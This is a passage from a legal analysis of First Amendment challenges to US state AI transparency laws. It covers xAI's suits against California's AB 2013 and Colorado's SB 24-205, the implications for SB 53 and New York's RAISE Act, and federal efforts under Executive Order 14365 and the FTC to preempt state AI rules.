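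### Reports that only the government reads

Some frontier AI reports are confidential, but that may not exempt them from First Amendment review. In *NetChoice*, California argued that the First Amendment did not apply to the confidential reports it required on children. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, relying on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the state their major donors' names. As Koh later pointed out, that case concerned freedom of association, not compelled speech.

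Koh used *Stolfi* to argue that courts should reserve strict scrutiny for reports that make someone express a political or ideological view. PhRMA wanted courts instead to presume that strict scrutiny applies to every report a company must file, unless the report counts as commercial speech. Under that presumption, she warned, the long-standing tax form on which charities describe their missions and finances would probably face strict scrutiny, because a charity's report isn't commercial.

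She drew on decisions from two other appeals courts. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a lawyer's compelled-speech objection to a tax form that asked who had paid him in cash, because he was only passing information to the government. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit applied a test close to rational-basis review to investment managers' confidential filings.

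Koh did not think publication by the government should necessarily change the analysis. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised had gone to charity. But it said the state could collect the same figures and publish them itself. On that reasoning, it is legally safer for a state to collect and publish a company's information than to make the company address the public, even if the same information ends up online.

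Koh's approach would not protect a requirement to give a political opinion in a confidential report. She thought *NetChoice* and *X Corp.* had reached the right results because the laws in both cases made companies give subjective opinions on fraught political issues. Her approach is also not binding, because Oregon's law survived under PhRMA's stricter method too and the court did not have to choose between them.

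## The first court tests of AI disclosure laws

*xAI v. Bonta* is the first known case in which an AI developer has asked a court to apply these precedents to a law about its models. The law is California's Assembly Bill 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. It covers training data and does not address catastrophic risk. But like SB 53, it requires developers to publish information about their models on their websites, so the judges have had to consider several questions that a challenge to SB 53 would raise.

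xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. A federal trial judge refused to block it in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and is not known to have ruled by 28 November.

### What AB 2013 makes developers publish

The law applies to companies that offer the public in California generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it covers many developers that SB 53 does not. It applies retroactively to models released since 2022, even those no longer in regular use, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

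Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data that covers at least twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the list from the judge's order. Most of the topics concern where the data came from and what it contains: its sources or owners, roughly how many data points it has, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also say whether it used synthetic data, which is generated by software. It must explain how the training data furthers the system's intended purpose and, if it cleaned or altered the data, why.

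Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the case, pointed out to the Ninth Circuit that the law does not require a developer to hand over the data itself or any source code. The law also exempts certain systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence.

### What xAI claimed

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed that January, devotes more space to property than to speech. xAI argued that it competes partly by finding good data that its rivals don't use, and that they could copy its models more easily if they knew what the data was. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. A secret is worthless once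 everybody knows it, xAI reasoned, so California would be taking the company's property and giving it to competitors.

*Monsanto* helps xAI less than that summary suggests. Monsanto had given federal regulators data about its pesticides, and the Court found no taking of the data it submitted after a 1978 law made clear that such data might be disclosed. California could argue that xAI also knew the rules when it released its more recent models in the state. That argument would be weaker for older models, because xAI says it began investing in its data in early 2023, before the bill was introduced.

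On speech, xAI argued that AB 2013 should face strict scrutiny because it makes a company state particular facts that it would rather keep to itself. xAI compared this to the fundraisers' disclosures in *Riley* and the moderation reports in *X Corp.* It also accused California of viewpoint discrimination, arguing that the exemptions show the state thinks some subjects deserve secrecy and others, such as creative writing, do not. As further evidence, it cited a statement in a legislative analysis of the bill that disclosure would help to "identify and mitigate biases". xAI concluded that California wanted to change its models' output by pressuring the company over their training data.

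xAI's argument about exemptions is weak. A legislature does not take sides in a debate by exempting the makers of aircraft software from a paperwork requirement, and the Institute for Law & AI also doubts that such exemptions amount to viewpoint discrimination. xAI has a stronger argument about the passage on bias.

xAI had a fallback for a court that preferred intermediate scrutiny. It argued that consumers care how well a model performs and can't judge that from a list of datasets. It would be more useful, the company said, for them to see reports from developers or outside certifiers who have tested the model.

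Finally, xAI claimed that AB 2013 is too vague to obey. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI said it could not tell whether a high-level summary meant 100 words or 100 pages. Because guessing wrong might break the law, a developer would have to publish more than necessary.

### Why Judge Bernal refused to block the law

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in Los Angeles denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He first considered whether the disclosures were commercial speech because, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, Ninth Circuit precedent requires courts to apply strict scrutiny to a duty to publish something directly to the public unless the speech is commercial.

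Bernal concluded that the disclosures were probably commercial speech. They do not propose a sale, but they give people information about a product they might buy or rely on, and the Ninth Circuit had treated such information as commercial before. He gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before trusting it on medical questions, and he saw nothing political in that. Some people might use the summaries to avoid models they suspect of political bias, but he thought customers were entitled to do so.

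Bernal was less thorough about the legislature's motives. He replied to xAI that a phrase in the analysis about data "riddled with" biases came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, not from a legislator. But xAI had also cited the more general sentence about identifying and mitigating biases, which Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quote as evidence of California's purposes. They argue that "bias" here is mostly a technical term. For instance, a traffic model trained only on weekday journeys is biased because its predictions for Sundays will be wrong. Bernal argued more convincingly that the law requires no statement about bias and gives officials no power over what a model learns or outputs.

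Bernal said xAI itself had named *Zauderer* as the right test, presumably as a fallback, since its motion had asked for strict scrutiny. He said he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. But he declined to use *Zauderer*, reasoning that the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising, and turned to the more demanding *Central Hudson* test.

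That choice is hard to reconcile with *CTIA* and the Ninth Circuit's other decisions applying *Zauderer* to disclosure requirements that serve purposes other than preventing deception. A trial judge in California must follow those decisions.

Applying *Central Hudson*, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he accepted that later evidence might show that the summaries have little value, or that California had demanded more than it needed. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not the likelihood of success that an injunction requires.

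xAI can object that Bernal put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Under *Central Hudson* the state has to justify its law. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, the online pornography case, the Supreme Court treated the challengers as likely to win because the government had not yet justified the law, even though the case had not reached trial. If the evidence before Bernal was too thin to show whether AB 2013 fits its purpose, xAI could say that the gap should have counted against California.

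The vagueness claim fared worse. Bernal pointed out that the law lists twelve specific topics after the phrase "high-level summary" and that xAI had used "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. He left open whether the law covers only data used in training or all the data a developer gathered while building the model.

The judge found that xAI had not shown that the law would reveal any trade secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as complaining of "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI could hardly describe its secrets in a public filing, but a company can ask a judge to read sensitive evidence under seal. With better evidence, the claim could still succeed at trial.

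### The appeal to the Ninth Circuit

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported that May. California replied in July that facts which help people choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech", in the words that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes.

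The main disagreement is over what counts as commercial speech. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which opposes xAI, the company wrote in its opening brief that the Supreme Court has "defined" commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. The group points out that the sentence xAI cited reads "usually defined". The correction is fair, but the Supreme Court has never said clearly what else the category includes, and xAI may be hoping that the Court will one day adopt the narrow definition.

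xAI also argued that it has no economic motive to publish these summaries, so they can't be commercial. The nonprofit answers that this would rule out most compelled disclosures. A drug company gains nothing by listing side effects, which is why the law has to require it. The Ninth Circuit made much the same observation in *Stolfi*, the drug-price case.

xAI has more to say against *Stolfi* itself. Oregon's drug makers reported to the state, while AB 2013 makes a developer address the public directly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology call the difference irrelevant because the public ends up reading the information either way. But the Supreme Court relied on a similar difference in *Riley*, the fundraisers' case. The issue matters for SB 53, which also requires publication on the developer's own website.

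The comparison with *X Corp.* is less convincing. A platform reveals an opinion when it explains its policy on hate speech, but a developer can say it licensed a million photographs without revealing one. xAI's brief therefore concentrated on the two topics that concern purposes. Its opponents reply that nobody argues over why developers clean their data, which is usually to remove duplicates and errors. The disclosure could be more controversial if a developer had removed material for political reasons.

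At the February hearing before Bernal, xAI compared its training data to a product's ingredients to show that the data was a trade secret. The comparison has some support in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit stopped Massachusetts from making tobacco companies disclose the ingredients of each brand. But it weakens xAI's speech claim, because ingredient lists are among the most familiar disclosures that the government requires. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the court that xAI "cannot have it both ways", although a recipe can be valuable property even if a label listing its contents is commercial speech. A company seeking to protect that property would need to rely on the Takings Clause rather than the First Amendment.

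In a joint brief, 28 scholars and civil society groups ask the court to apply the *Zauderer* test and list people who would use the disclosures. Financial advisers have to understand the tools they rely on for clients, and hospitals and other businesses may be liable for privacy breaches or copyright infringement in the products they buy. The groups and scholars also cite public health and the protection of children as reasons for the law. Some of these uses are speculative, because a summary that gives only ranges and general descriptions may not be detailed enough to settle whether a business is liable.

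In a brief, AI researchers responded more directly to xAI's claim that customers care only about performance. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports their warning that undisclosed training data can hide "benchmark contamination". A contaminated model has already seen the questions it is later tested on, so its score overstates its ability. Customers who compare models by test scores therefore have a reason to ask what the models were trained on.

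The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates for free speech, also took California's side. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues for relaxed review of laws that bring accurate information about products to the public, because a few large companies otherwise control what anyone can learn about AI systems. It supported Bernal's result on the speech claim and, in its public statements, took no position on trade secrets.

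Atkins reported that the three judges appeared sceptical of xAI at the November argument. Judges' questions do not reliably predict their votes, but these judges raised *Stolfi* and *Sanchez*, which bind the panel. A three-judge panel must follow the Ninth Circuit's earlier published decisions unless the Supreme Court or a larger panel has superseded them. In July a request to put *Stolfi* on hold was pending at the Supreme Court, so xAI's longer-term chances may depend on that court.

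### What each possible ruling would mean for SB 53

The panel could affirm without saying much about the First Amendment. It might hold that xAI brought too little evidence or faced no urgent harm. Law360 reports that the state made a further filing to Bernal after the February hearing, and that xAI complained California had not properly said whether it planned any enforcement. A short unpublished decision on such grounds would not bind later panels. SB 53's legal position would then be the same as it is now, with *Stolfi* and part of *Sanchez* supporting the law and *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* weighing against it.

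A ruling that AB 2013 passes under *Zauderer* would be California's best result, but it might not settle much about SB 53. The dispute over SB 53 is whether a company's assessment of catastrophic risk is factual and uncontroversial. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says that xAI has dropped its argument that AB 2013's training data summaries are controversial. If so, the judges have little reason to explain what would make a disclosure about AI controversial. The ruling would leave the simpler parts of SB 53's transparency reports, like a model's release date and intended uses, close to safe, but not the risk assessments.

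If the panel follows Bernal in applying *Central Hudson*, California would have to prove that SB 53 serves its purpose and does not demand too much. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that even this intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis for suing and could delay laws for long periods. It quotes Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, who worries that repeated requests for injunctions would cause the laws to go in and out of effect unpredictably.

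xAI has unintentionally given California some help with that test. To show that AB 2013 was badly designed, the company complained that it "does not compel developers to alert the public to risks or dangers". SB 53 comes much closer to doing that. xAI also said that reports on tests of a finished model are worth more to consumers than descriptions of its data, and a large developer's report under SB 53 must summarise tests for catastrophic risk. Tests of that kind are not what most customers look for when they compare chatbots, so the argument does not transfer perfectly. But a company that wanted to call SB 53's reports useless would have to explain away what xAI told the court.

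Strict scrutiny would be far worse for the state, but how much worse would depend on why the court applied it. If the judges objected only to the two questions about purposes, or found that California wanted to influence what models say, the ruling might affect only AB 2013. If they held that a disclosure is commercial only when it proposes a sale, SB 53's published framework and reports would almost certainly face strict scrutiny too. According to Transformer, nearly any disclosure law, about AI or anything else, could then be at risk. A panel could hardly go that far without contradicting *Stolfi* and *Sanchez*, so such a ruling is more likely to come from a larger panel or the Supreme Court.

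SB 53 might survive even then. Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have. The usual difficulty is that a less burdensome measure might work, such as the voluntary reports that the *Sanchez* majority preferred. The legislature's finding that some developers' voluntary reports fell short would help California answer that objection. A challenger would reply that the state could collect the same information confidentially and publish what the public needs.

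A win for xAI on its other claims would threaten SB 53 less. xAI complained that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential. SB 53, by contrast, lets developers redact trade secrets. A ruling that "high-level summary" is too vague would be based on AB 2013's wording, although a developer might use the same reasoning to challenge looser wording in SB 53, such as the requirement that a developer describe how it "approaches" each topic.

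### How New York's courts might treat the RAISE Act

A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal trial judges in New York hearing a challenge to the state's RAISE Act. They must follow the Second Circuit, which has long read *Zauderer* broadly. In 2009, for example, it applied *Zauderer* to uphold New York City's requirement that chain restaurants print calorie counts on their menus.

The most relevant recent decision in New York is *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025). A state law requires businesses to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" when they use customers' personal data to set individual prices. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in July 2025, arguing that the notice would make shoppers suspicious of prices that might well be discounts.

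Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal trial court in Manhattan dismissed the suit that October. He applied *Zauderer* and held that the notice was factual and uncontroversial. This went further than Bernal's order, because the dismissal meant that, in Rakoff's view, the challenger would lose even if it proved everything in its complaint. The Second Circuit is not known to have ruled in the case.

Rakoff's decision would help New York argue over which First Amendment test applies to the RAISE Act, but the retailers' notice was easier to defend on the facts. The notice is one sentence beside the price, and whether an algorithm used someone's data has a yes-or-no answer. A frontier AI framework is a long document about dangers that may never materialise, and customers will rarely see it when they pay. However, AI developers could not make the retailers' complaint that New York had dictated every word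 of their notice.

A developer would instead cite *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996). Vermont had required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The state argued that consumers wanted to know about the hormone, but did not claim that the milk was dangerous. The Second Circuit blocked the law because consumers' curiosity was not a good enough reason for it. New York does claim a danger, which makes the RAISE Act easier to defend, but a developer that considers the danger imaginary would argue that the act also serves only curiosity.

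New York is also defending a law that closely resembles the California law at issue in *X Corp.* Governor Hochul signed the Stop Hiding Hate Act in December 2024, three months after the Ninth Circuit ruled against California. The act requires much the same reports from large social media companies. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI owns the social network that X Corp. operates. X Corp. sued over the New York law in June 2025, arguing that the state had copied a law the Ninth Circuit had already found probably unconstitutional. By then California had settled its own case and agreed not to enforce the disputed parts.

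X Corp. added that the bill's sponsors had refused to discuss changes with it because of Musk's record on content moderation, and it took this as proof that they were targeting a viewpoint. Nothing comparable is known about the RAISE Act, whose final text follows a California law that Anthropic supported. No decision in the New York case is known. If the state wins, judges in New York and California will have disagreed about nearly identical reports, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to step in.

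Another New York law requires social media sites to publish a policy on how they handle complaints about "hateful conduct". Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs a legal blog and co-wrote the main article defending speech rights in AI output, sued over the law. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit indicated that the state can make a business disclose facts about the terms on which it provides a service, but it did not decide the case. It first asked New York's highest court to interpret the law, partly because it was unclear whether sites had to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct.

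A challenge to the RAISE Act would probably involve the same issue, because developers must organise their frameworks around the state's definition of catastrophic risk. New York could answer that the definition only specifies which dangers they must write about.

### No known lawsuit over the frontier laws

As of late November 2026, there are no known lawsuits over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois' SB 315. This is partly because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027 and developers in Illinois have until 2028 to publish their frameworks. Companies can challenge a law before it applies to them, as xAI did with AB 2013, but they often wait to see how regulators interpret it.

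Developers have not challenged SB 53 in court, although it has been in force since January 2026. The small amount of extra work it requires probably explains this better than timing does. The few companies it covers mostly published safety documents already, and they can redact their secrets. A suit would also invite the public to ask what a developer did not want to say about the risk of mass casualties.

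xAI's own conduct fits this explanation. It published a frontier AI framework on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued to avoid describing its training data, and its motion against AB 2013 even cites the document. That does not stop xAI from challenging SB 53 later, because a company can obey a law while disputing it. It would, however, make it harder to persuade a judge that writing the framework was an intolerable burden.

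## Federal use of the First Amendment against state AI laws

No AI developer is known to have sued over a frontier safety law, but the Trump administration has been trying since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. It turned first to Congress, where a budget bill contained a 10-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025. An attempt to add it to a defence spending bill also failed, according to Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told federal agencies to act against state laws without waiting for Congress.

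### What the order tells agencies to do

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complained that state AI laws create a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes, that they increasingly make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond their state's borders. He singled out only Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", claiming that it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

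The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation. The order specifically lists challenges to laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or are preempted (overridden) by existing federal regulations. Free speech challenges are covered only by a catch-all for laws that are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment".

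The instructions to the Commerce Department address speech more specifically. The department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and refer some of them to the Task Force. At a minimum, the list had to identify laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

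The wording about disclosure could reach SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The wording about truthful outputs would have fit SB 1047 better, because that bill might have required a developer to train its model, before release, to refuse to give a working recipe for a nerve agent. Such a recipe is truthful, so training the model to refuse alters a truthful output. None of the later laws itself requires a refusal.

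The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, was instructed to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. Under the legal theory, which is based on consumer protection rather than free speech, a company that changed its model's truthful answers to satisfy a state would be deceiving its customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, had to consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

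The order also required the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for some of the remaining funds in a $42.5 billion broadband programme, as far as federal law allows. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) puts the amount at stake at about $21 billion. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.

### Why state laws stayed in force

The order did not and could not cancel any state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties, statutes passed by Congress and the regulations those statutes authorise override conflicting state law, but a president's wishes alone do not. President George W. Bush told state courts to give new hearings to Mexican prisoners whom the police had never informed of their right to contact their consulate. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the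 president's memorandum did not override the state's procedural rules.

Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline deregulation, where Congress expressly barred states from regulating prices and routes. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI, so the administration has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Until it does, developers must obey SB 53.

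Withholding grants does not require showing that a state law is invalid. However, Congress created the broadband programme, and Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Roll Call (*State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order*, 2026) that the executive branch has limited power to change the conditions on such grants by itself. He called the whole plan a collection of "faulty legal theories" and questioned whether the FCC and the FTC had authority to preempt state AI laws.

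### The Task Force, the list and the Utah memo

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force on 9 January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo repeats the order's grounds for challenging state laws, which are interstate commerce, federal preemption and any other illegality. By March the Task Force had filed no lawsuits, partly because the order called for Commerce to first identify which laws to challenge.

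Commerce's list was due on 11 March. Lawyers writing for Mondaq that month thought it might include SB 53, the RAISE Act and California's training-data law, AB 2013. It is unclear whether Commerce published the list, and as of late November 2026 no federal list naming SB 53 or the RAISE Act is known. The FCC has 90 days from the list's publication to begin its proceeding. The Task Force is not known to have sued over any of the three frontier laws, although some lawyers expected a compelled-speech challenge when Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

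The White House tried to stop a frontier AI bill in Utah. HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of large frontier models to publish public safety and child protection plans, assess risks, report certain safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. In February 2026, after the bill cleared a state House committee, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-page memo calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". The memo gave no legal justification, according to Roll Call, which obtained it.

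The omission matters because HB 286 was the kind of disclosure law that the order told Commerce to check against the First Amendment. If the White House thought the bill compelled speech, the memo was an obvious place to tell Utah's legislators. The bill's child protection plans also made it an awkward target, since the order exempts lawful child safety rules from the federal legislation it calls for. Fiefia had already objected that a national framework should come from Congress.

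This kind of pressure may have influenced states more than the threat of lawsuits did. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, slightly fewer than the 121 enacted by the same date in 2025. But they came from 29 states, down from 39, and legislators had shifted towards child safety and data centres, two areas the order had said federal legislation should leave to the states. Babwah Brennen treats the order as a possible but unproven influence on these choices. The order did not deter Illinois, which enacted SB 315 that same month.

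### *xAI v. Weiser*

xAI started what became the federal government's first court case against a state AI law. On 9 April 2026, the company sued Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, over SB 24-205, the law that Trump had singled out. Colorado enacted the law in 2024, and it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

SB 24-205 concerned "high-risk" AI systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and healthcare. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability and other protected characteristics. They also had to tell the state, the public and the businesses using their systems how they evaluated and reduced those risks.

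xAI brought six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, drawing on the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. Its main speech claim was that Colorado would make it change what Grok says. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) quotes xAI's argument that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model". The company would have to adjust how Grok chooses what to include in an answer, add guardrails or give different weight to parts of its training data. In xAI's view, all this would make Grok express the state's opinions about fairness. It also attacked the disclosure duties as compelled speech.

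This claim goes further than the one in xAI's California case, which is about documents the company has to write, because it treats Grok's answers as xAI's own expression. The courts have not settled whether a model's outputs are protected speech. If they are, xAI had a helpful precedent in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), where the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

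The ACLU (2026) took a different position in a July 2026 comment to the FTC about the same Colorado law. It accepted that a developer makes protected editorial choices when it decides what a chatbot may say, and it compared documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec to the content moderation rules in *Moody*. But it argued that using a model to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home is conduct, and that a state can forbid discrimination in such decisions whether a person or a computer makes them.

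The ACLU relied on *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973) for this argument. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld an order that a newspaper stop sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women, because the advertisements furthered illegal discrimination in hiring. The ACLU also disputed the premise that anti-discrimination rules make models less accurate. It cited a LinkedIn algorithm that had recommended men over women because men were more aggressive in looking for jobs, not because they were better qualified. Correcting such a fault makes the results more useful to an employer.

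The ACLU's distinction works well for software that only ranks applicants. It is harder to apply to Grok, because the same model scores CVs for employers and answers questions about race and history, and retraining it for hiring might change those answers. Colorado could reply that the law required only reasonable care in high-risk uses, so xAI might have complied with a safeguard that operated only when an employer used Grok for hiring. That safeguard would not have changed Grok's political answers, which would have made *303 Creative* much less relevant.

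The distinction between expressive and non-expressive uses of AI also matters for frontier safety. The ACLU lists cyberattacks among the non-expressive uses, which is similar to Salib and colleagues' view of SB 1047. Its letter is less clear about whether advice on weapons is expressive.

### Why the Justice Department argued equal protection

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join xAI's suit, and the court allowed it. PPC Land (2026) describes this as the first time the federal government had directly joined litigation over a state AI law. Unlike xAI's main claim, the department's complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause, arguing that SB 24-205 both compelled and authorised discrimination.

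The first half of that argument attacked the duty to avoid unequal effects. The department argued that developers could meet this duty only by treating people differently because of their race, sex or religion. The second half corresponds to the law's exemption for using AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The department did not make a First Amendment claim of its own, though it did complain about the law's effect on what models say. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports its complaint that the law distorted models' outputs. MLex's *US DOJ joins xAI lawsuit challenging Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general, as saying that states could not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

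A likely reason is that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government intervene in a private suit that alleges a denial of equal protection because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Attorney General must first certify that the case is of general public importance. No similar provision covers free speech. A frontier safety law would be difficult to attack on equal protection grounds, because SB 53 and its successors do not classify anyone by race or sex or require developers to consider unequal effects.

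Colorado then repealed SB 24-205 and replaced it with SB 26-189. According to Moriarty, the new law makes existing federal and state civil rights laws the standard for judging AI systems in housing, employment, lending and other important decisions. There is no known ruling on xAI's speech claim. Courts normally dismiss a challenge to a repealed law as moot, although a company can amend its complaint to challenge the replacement. Developers can therefore take from the case a detailed argument that safety or fairness duties compel changes to a model's speech, but no precedent that accepts it.

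### The FTC's proposal

The FTC published its proposed statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. It argued that AI companies may be deceiving customers if they secretly steer a model's answers towards an ideological goal, and that a state law requiring them to do so is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (FTC 2026 announcement). Its example was again Colorado's law, which the state had already replaced. The FTC's two commissioners both voted for the proposal, and the agency took public comments until 31 July. No final version is known.

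Some of the sharpest comments invoked the First Amendment against the FTC. In a joint comment with two other groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued that the FTC's proposal would make the government the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. The ACLU pointed out that the Supreme Court in *Moody* had refused to let states correct a perceived political imbalance on social media, and said the FTC was attempting the same thing with chatbots.

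Moriarty reads the proposal more narrowly, as letting the FTC sue over a company's claims about its model but not over the model's answers, so a company could openly sell a left-wing chatbot. But the FTC also treats selling a general-purpose model as an implied promise that its answers are free of ideology. To prove that a company had broken that promise, the agency would have to decide which answers were ideological, so a weaker form of the objection still applies.

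A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently. Berin Szóka of TechFreedom called this "a form of compelled speech barred by the First Amendment", since companies would have to label themselves as partisans. If a company had advertised its model as neutral, the FTC could reasonably answer that the *Zauderer* test was designed for correcting misleading advertising. Without such an advertisement, the label looks more like the reports in *X Corp.*, which the ACLU cites against the FTC. An AI developer could cite *X Corp.* against SB 53 for much the same reason.

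Few people defend the preemption argument, even among those who dislike state AI laws. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that state rules on AI bias violate the free speech rights of developers and users, but it doubts that the ban on deceptive practices is the right tool. It suggests that the administration challenge burdens on interstate trade instead. The ACLU cited *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a case about a drug's warning label, in which the Supreme Court refused to accept a federal agency's unsupported claim that state law interfered with its goals.

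Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would barely affect the frontier laws. Publishing a safety framework deceives no one, and SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as the FTC Act arguably already does. The theory would be a greater threat to a future law like SB 1047. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC would let companies impose limits to prevent cyberattacks and block content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect. Advice about biological weapons might not fall under either exception, although few customers would feel deceived by a refusal to give it.

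### Whether the government can assert a company's speech rights

A federal speech challenge to SB 53 would face a problem that xAI's suits do not, because the right not to speak belongs to the developers California compels to publish, not to the federal government. When the United States sues a state, it usually claims an interest of its own. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), for example, it argued successfully that federal immigration law overrode much of a state immigration law. Unlike a compelled-speech claim, the Task Force's two named grounds fit that pattern, since the federal government has an interest in enforcing its own statutes and in keeping trade between the states open.

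The closest precedents are about other constitutional rights, and they favour the states. In *United States v. Mattson* (1979), the government sued Montana officials over the treatment of people with intellectual disabilities in a state institution. The Ninth Circuit held that the government could not sue to protect other people's constitutional rights unless Congress had authorised it. The Third Circuit reached a similar result a year later in the government's suit against Philadelphia over police brutality. *Mattson* would bind a federal judge in California, but not one in New York or Illinois.

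The government tried again in 2021, when the Biden administration sued Texas over a law that let private citizens sue anyone who helped with an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy. A trial judge allowed the suit and blocked the law, an appeals court put his order on hold, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the United States could sue. The Justice Department could therefore still ask the Supreme Court to reject *Mattson*, but a suit over a state AI law would be a poor test case, because a developer can easily sue for itself.

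The Justice Department can more easily support a company that has already sued. Federal law lets the department file a statement of interest in any court, which works like an amicus brief and does not require the government to have its own claim. It filed one in August 2026 to support xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports. It could do the same in a suit over SB 53, but only if a developer brought one.

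### Federal proposals that would also compel disclosure

The administration and some members of Congress want federal rules to replace state AI laws, and several of their proposals would also require developers to disclose information. The First Amendment was written as a limit on Congress, so a developer that objects to a state-required safety report as compelled speech could make the same argument against a federal one.

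Trump's order directs Commerce to look for state disclosure duties that violate the First Amendment and the FCC to consider a federal disclosure duty in their place. These instructions are consistent if the federal standard would require less disclosure, or disclosure only of undisputed facts. But the order doesn't specify what the standard would require, and an FCC rule requiring companies to assess catastrophic risk would raise the same dispute over *Zauderer* as SB 53.

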